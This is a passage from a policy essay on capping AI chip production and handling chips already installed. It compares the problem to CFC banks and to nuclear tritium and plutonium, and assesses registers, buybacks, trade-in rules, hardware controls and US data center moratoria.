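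The usual reply is that finding an efficient method takes far more computation than using it. Someone who already had a method for building superintelligence might, after years of study, fit it into a single data center, but researchers have to discover the method first. They do this by testing ideas, often on increasingly large models, because what helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI likewise expects slower growth in computing power to mean fewer or smaller experiments and make new algorithms harder to find.

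The reply is strongest against the claim that a limit would make no difference, but it doesn't show that progress would stop. Researchers limited to the stock at the end of 2026 would still have far more chips than those who developed the methods behind GPT-6 Astra, and could spend years testing ideas on them. Epoch AI expects companies to keep doing research and training new models even with a fixed amount of computing power.

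Better algorithms also make the remaining chips more dangerous. If researchers found a way to train a model like Astra on one server, anyone with a large data center could use the same method with hundreds of thousands of times as much computing power. A limit on new chips would delay that discovery but leave those data centers in place.

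## Rules for equipment that already exists

To reach those data centers, governments would need rules for chips that companies have already installed. Governments have faced this problem before. The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone, but did not cover the CFCs inside existing equipment. Arms-control negotiators have also considered production limits on two nuclear materials, one of which decays within decades while the other hardly decays.

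### CFCs left in refrigerators and foam

In the 1970s, most CFCs went into products such as spray cans and solvents and escaped almost at once. As governments restricted those uses, manufacturers put a growing share into refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, which leak slowly. Scientists call the gas still inside such products a bank. Under the Montreal Protocol, all countries agreed to stop making the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010, but the treaty doesn't prohibit leaks from banks. According to SciTechDaily, earlier analyses had found the banks too small to do much harm, so policymakers let them remain.

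*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) combined production records and leak rates with atmospheric measurements and found that the banks were larger than international assessments had suggested. It estimated that, if nobody recovered the banks, their leaks could cause as much warming as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the roughly 7 billion tonnes the European Union had pledged to cut from its emissions between 2019 and 2030. The leaks could also delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. In the paper's model, chlorine over Antarctica returns to its 1980 level in 2080, compared with 2074 if every bank had been destroyed in 2020 and 2067 if they had been destroyed in 2000.

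In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate that the bank of CFC-11 peaked at about 2 million tonnes around 1995, fell to 1.27 million by 2010 and stood at 680,000 in 2025 (range 350,000 to 950,000). About a third of the peak amount was therefore still in old products 30 years later. They expect another 980,000 tonnes to escape by 2100 if illegal production was moderate. Proper disposal of old products could prevent about half of that if it started in 2025, or 42% if it started in 2030.

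Poor knowledge of the banks also makes cheating harder to detect. CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly between 2014 and 2018. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculated that leaks from banks were falling faster than total emissions, which points to new production. Liu and colleagues attribute more of the rise to old products reaching the end of their lives, so they think others have overestimated illegal production. Inspectors who discovered a secret data center could have similar trouble telling whether its chips were made before or after a limit took effect.

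Many developing countries are only now preparing inventories of their banks. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, October 2026) reported that the Protocol's fund was helping 127 of them with these inventories and with plans for collecting and disposing of the banks.

The Protocol has succeeded anyway, and the ozone layer shows signs of recovery. Lickley and colleagues attribute much of the improvement since 2000 to the decline of methyl chloroform. This solvent lasts only about five years in the atmosphere, so ending production reduced it faster than longer-lived chemicals.

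### Tritium and plutonium

Many nuclear warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to strengthen the explosion. About 5.5% of any supply decays each year, so half is gone in a little over 12 years. A 1988 proposal in *Science* would have used this decay to force the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their arsenals. If both stopped making tritium, each would have to retire some warheads and use the tritium from those to keep the others working. A supply just large enough for 10,000 warheads would support about 7,500 after five years and 5,700 after ten.

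Plutonium-239, the explosive material in many warheads, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A stock loses less than 0.2% in 50 years, so ending production would leave existing arsenals almost unchanged. For this reason, states have argued for decades about whether a treaty ending production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons should also cover existing stocks. Pakistan says that a treaty that excludes existing stocks would lock in India's advantage, while the United States and several other nuclear powers have wanted to restrict only future production.

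The table compares accelerators with these materials. The leak rates for CFCs come from *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022).

| Stock | Share lost each year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 0.003% | 24,000 years |
| Accelerators, if they leave only by breaking down | 0.4–0.8% | More than 80 years, if they never wore out |
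| CFCs in long-lasting products such as foam | As little as 2% | 34 years |
| Tritium | 5.5% | 12 years |
| CFCs in many cooling systems | 10–20% | 3–7 years |
| Accelerators, if owners discard a fifth each year | 20% | 3 years |

Accelerators appear near both ends of the table because their owners decide when most of them retire. The 1988 proposal depended on the fact that no government can slow the decay of tritium, but chip owners would keep old hardware running longer if new chips were scarce. Chips therefore have short lifetimes, like tritium, only while better ones are on sale, and would last longer, more like plutonium, once a limit took effect.

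Old refrigerators are the closest match in this respect, since their owners also choose when to scrap them. But CFCs do their damage after they escape from the equipment, whereas a chip can contribute to a dangerous model only while someone is running the chip. The damage from CFCs also grows roughly in proportion to the amount released, so a treaty that exempts some of them still achieves most of its purpose. But a small remaining stock of chips, like a small stock of plutonium, could be enough to cause what a chip treaty is meant to prevent.

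### Five rules for installed chips

A flow cap could come with other rules that either act on installed chips directly or make the cap itself reduce the stock sooner.

| Rule | How soon it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips and gather them in monitored sites | Within weeks for large sites, later for small ones | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Allow a new chip only when its buyer destroys old ones | At once | Buyers can destroy chips that were already out of use |
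| Buy chips back and destroy them | As fast as governments can find and pay for them | High cost |
| Limit spare parts | Over a decade or more | Owners can take parts from broken cards |
| Cut production steeply at the start | First year for new supply, about fifth year for the stock | Installed chips keep running |

### Gathering chips in monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose controlling what installed chips do instead of waiting for them to go out of use. Their agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and monitor them.

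The treaty notes from If Anyone Builds It explain how a nearly identical rule, which also covers clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, would work. A large data center could stay where it is, under the same owner, while inspectors check how the chips are used. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The notes estimate that governments could locate the large data centers in days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters would take longer, partly because the monitored sites might need more room. One option is a staged deadline: 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Staging would keep the work within the inspectors' capacity, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

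The threshold of 16 follows from the limits on training. At half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone could therefore reach the monitored range with unregistered chips, but reaching the prohibited range would be slow.

The weak point is clusters with more than those 16 chips but fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can spot. According to the notes, it is "unclear" whether data centers with 1,000 chips can be found, and finding those with fewer than 100 is expected to be difficult. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the prohibited threshold in 12 days. But it would need decades to repeat Astra's training, so the clusters that are hardest to find are too small to train models that match the leading ones of 2026 with current methods. Better algorithms would gradually weaken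 that protection.

Monitoring makes chip lifetimes matter much less, because an old chip in a monitored site can't do forbidden work. The register would also give governments the chip counts they need for the other rules.

### New chips for old ones

A council that sets a replacement quota has to guess how many chips owners will retire. It could avoid guessing by letting a factory deliver a new chip only after the buyer has destroyed old ones in front of an inspector. Under this rule, if owners kept their chips longer, factories would make fewer new ones.

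The exchange would have to be measured in H100-equivalents, because trading one A100 for one B200 would multiply the computing power sevenfold. To keep the total level, the buyer of a B200 would have to destroy about seven A100s. Requiring buyers to destroy two old H100-equivalents for each new one would shrink the total with every trade.

However, old chips can be very cheap. At March 2026 resale prices, 18 second-hand V100s cost about $1,100 and had as much computing power as one B200. If those V100s had been sitting in a warehouse, destroying them for credit would not take any working chips out of service, and the installed stock would grow. Inspectors could refuse credit for any chip that was not on a register of working chips when the limit began.

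Even without a register, buyers would soon run out of cheap chips to destroy. Destroying all the accelerators that Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 and 2023 would offset only about two weeks of production at the rate expected for the end of 2026. After that, buyers would have to destroy chips that were still profitable. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run earns about $17,500 a year after running costs, so few owners would give up two or more of them for one B200 unless they were short of electricity.

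### Buying chips back

Governments could also buy working chips from their owners and destroy them. This is the only one of the five rules that could shrink the stock by half within a year or so. Buying half of the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents would cost about $800 billion at $30,000 each, about what an H100 cost in mid-2025.

Many owners would refuse that price. An owner who clears $17,500 a year from an H100 makes $30,000 in under two years, and under a flow cap could expect the chip to keep earning for much longer. A voluntary program would therefore attract mostly chips already close to retirement. To avoid this, governments could force owners to sell, or buy the chips before the cap raises prices.

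Some people have suggested a deal without payment, in which the United States and China would each destroy a set fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. Each government could watch the other crush its chips, which is easier than checking what millions of chips are computing. But destroying chips ends useful work, such as medical research and safety testing, that could continue under monitoring.

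### What happens when inspectors miss some chips

Suppose two countries agree to destroy 90% of their chips, but inspectors have missed 5% of one country's stock. Of every 100 units there, they know about 95 and destroy 90% of those. That leaves 9.5 known units and 5 hidden ones, or 14.5 in all, almost half as much again as the intended 10. In general, if the treaty requires destroying a fraction d and inspectors miss a fraction m, the fraction left is

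1 − d × (1 − m)

The right-hand column of the table uses a miss rate of 22%, the share of accelerators that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner in the records Koopmanschap and Barten used. Governments could presumably trace more accelerators than public researchers can.

| Share to destroy | Intended remainder | Remainder if inspectors miss 5% | Remainder if they miss 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 61% |
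| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 23% |

A modest cut in existing chips can work even if the count is inaccurate, but a deep cut needs an accurate count, because hidden, unmonitored chips make up a larger share of those that remain. If 5% of 53 million H100-equivalents were hidden, that would be about 2.6 million, ten times what OpenAI had at the site where it probably trained Astra.

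People who have discussed such deals disagree about how accurate the counts would be. Some think intelligence agencies could estimate the other side's total to within 5%, since companies keep ordinary business records and have had no reason to hide chips. Skeptics reply that public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50%, and that China might not trust American companies' production records.

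Scientists made the same kind of error with CFCs. They used to estimate a bank by subtracting all past emissions from all reported production. If factories reported making 100 tonnes and 90 had escaped, the bank was estimated at 10 tonnes. If the factories had really made 105, it held 15. Lickley and colleagues found in 2020 that adding 5% to reported production of CFC-11 increased the estimated size of the 2011 bank by about 50%. Their 2022 paper estimated that actual production had exceeded reported production by 9% for CFC-12 and by 50% for one fire-extinguishing chemical, though the second figure is less certain.

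Chip records should be better than that, since inspectors would need to monitor fewer than 20 plants and chips don't leak. But the records would also have to cover chips made before the treaty, when no inspectors were in the plants.

### Spare parts and a steep phase-down

Counting spare processors and memory against production quotas would discourage repairs, so the stock of chips would shrink more like a stock of tritium. The effect would be slow because few faults need a new processor or memory. If the rule raised permanent losses from 0.5% to 5% a year, half the stock would still be running after 13 years, about the same as for tritium. Owners could also combine parts from broken cards. If half the broken cards had a bad processor and the rest had a bad circuit board, technicians could build one working card from one of each kind, which would halve the losses.

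A steeper phase-down would keep the stock of chips smaller. In the earlier example, production fell each year by a fifth of its starting rate, and the stock peaked at about 2.7 times its starting level. If production instead fell to 20% of its starting rate in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and then zero, the stock would peak only 26% above its starting level and fall below that level before the end of the fifth year. This assumes six-year chip lives and the same 2.5-fold growth beforehand. During the phase-down, factories would make about a third of a year's output at the starting rate, compared with two years' worth in the earlier example.

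The steep schedule gives chipmakers and their customers almost no time to adjust, so governments would find it harder to accept. It would also make chips scarce immediately, which gives owners an early reason to keep using the ones they have for longer. If they kept every chip for eight years instead of six, the stock would stay above its starting level until late in the seventh year.

### Safeguards that come only with new chips

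Future chips could include controls that report their location, restrict what they do or let regulators switch them off. The treaty notes cite estimates that controls able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Deploying the controls in new chips might take about four more years. The drafters think adding controls to old chips could take one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

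If only new chips had the controls, the controls would spread as new chips replaced or outnumbered old ones. The table shows the share of computing power that would have them, assuming six-year chip lives and controls on every chip made from the first day of the limit. A quota of 18% of the starting rate would hold the stock steady in the long run.

| Production after the first day | Share with controls after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
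|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| Freeze | 48% | 75% | 88% |
| Quota of 18% | 14% | 35% | 58% |
| Halt | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no cap, nearly all computing power would have controls within three years, though there would be far more of it. The tighter the cap, the longer uncontrolled chips make up most of the stock. A government that wants the stock to be both small and controlled would have to add controls to old chips, or require buyers to destroy old chips in exchange for new ones with controls.

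New chips could also require a digital license that regulators renewed every few months. Without a renewed license, a chip would stop working, however well its owner maintained it. This would give chips made after the limit a fixed life, but it would not affect the tens of millions of H100-equivalents sold before it.

### Moratoria on data centers

In 2026, American state and local governments began limiting data centers rather than the chips inside them. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), at least 100 local governments had approved pauses by July. New York became the first state to impose one, with an executive order that suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Most supporters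 of these measures were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and only some about AI itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause in March. Their bill covers sites that use more than 20 megawatts and have either high-power server racks or liquid cooling, as well as any facility that develops or runs AI at scale. *Resolved*, a 2026 essay for student debaters, points out that the pause has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and utility prices. The bill had gained little support in Congress by July.

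These measures are flow caps on buildings, meaning they limit new construction but leave existing data centers open. They restrict computing power only to the extent that companies can't put better chips in existing buildings. According to Brookings, New York's order concerns permits, so an owner who could replace old chips without a new permit could presumably continue to do so. *Resolved* reports that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also covers expansions and upgrades of existing sites. That bill might stop owners from replacing chips even within a site's existing power supply, depending on how regulators defined an upgrade.

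Such swaps can add a lot of computing power. By the earlier estimates, a megawatt runs about 1,250 A100s, which supply 390 H100-equivalents, or 480 GB300s, which supply about 1,090 even if each is no faster than a B200. Replacing a hall of A100s with GB300s would therefore multiply its computing power by 2.8 without a new building or more electricity. The gain would be smaller in most data centers, because most of the world's computing power is already in recent chips.

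Owners therefore tend to retire chips sooner under a cap on buildings and keep them longer under a cap on chips. If a country imposed both limits, owners would stop swapping old chips for new ones, but they would have little reason to retire any.

A national moratorium also doesn't limit the number of chips worldwide. *Resolved* argues that companies would instead build in the Persian Gulf, Europe or Southeast Asia, and build more small data centers at home. Under New York's threshold, a company could build five sites of just under 50 megawatts and house more computing power than OpenAI had at Abilene in March 2026. Moving abroad would take time and money, so a moratorium would still delay some projects. Accelerators that could not be installed in the United States would go elsewhere, unless factories made fewer of them.

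### The case for limiting production alone

Each rule for installed chips would make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors would need access to data centers that hold company secrets and perhaps military work, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. Governments would have to search for small clusters, compensate owners and settle arguments about how many chips each side had. A flow cap, by contrast, requires inspectors only at the chip factories and their main suppliers. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree on production first and deal with existing equipment later.

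A flow cap also limits what a government could use if it quit the treaty. Suppose a treaty monitored every data center but let production grow 2.5-fold a year. After three years, a country whose stock had grown with the world's would have almost 16 times as many H100-equivalents as at the start, and could use them all as soon as it expelled the inspectors. If production had been frozen instead, the country would have 3.7 times its original stock, and if production had been halted, slightly less than it began with. Building more would take months or years even if its factories were ready to restart. This advantage of a cap comes from fewer chips being made, so it doesn't depend on how soon old chips retire.

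Limiting only production at first makes the other rules harder to add later. A cap raises the value of installed chips, so governments would have to pay more to buy them back, and owners would have more reason to hide them. A register would be easiest to make before the cap begins, while companies still have ordinary sales records and little reason to falsify them. Destroying the CFC banks in 2000 would have done more good than destroying them in 2020, but those banks were at least shrinking in the meantime, whereas the stock of installed chips might hardly shrink in the first few years of a cap.
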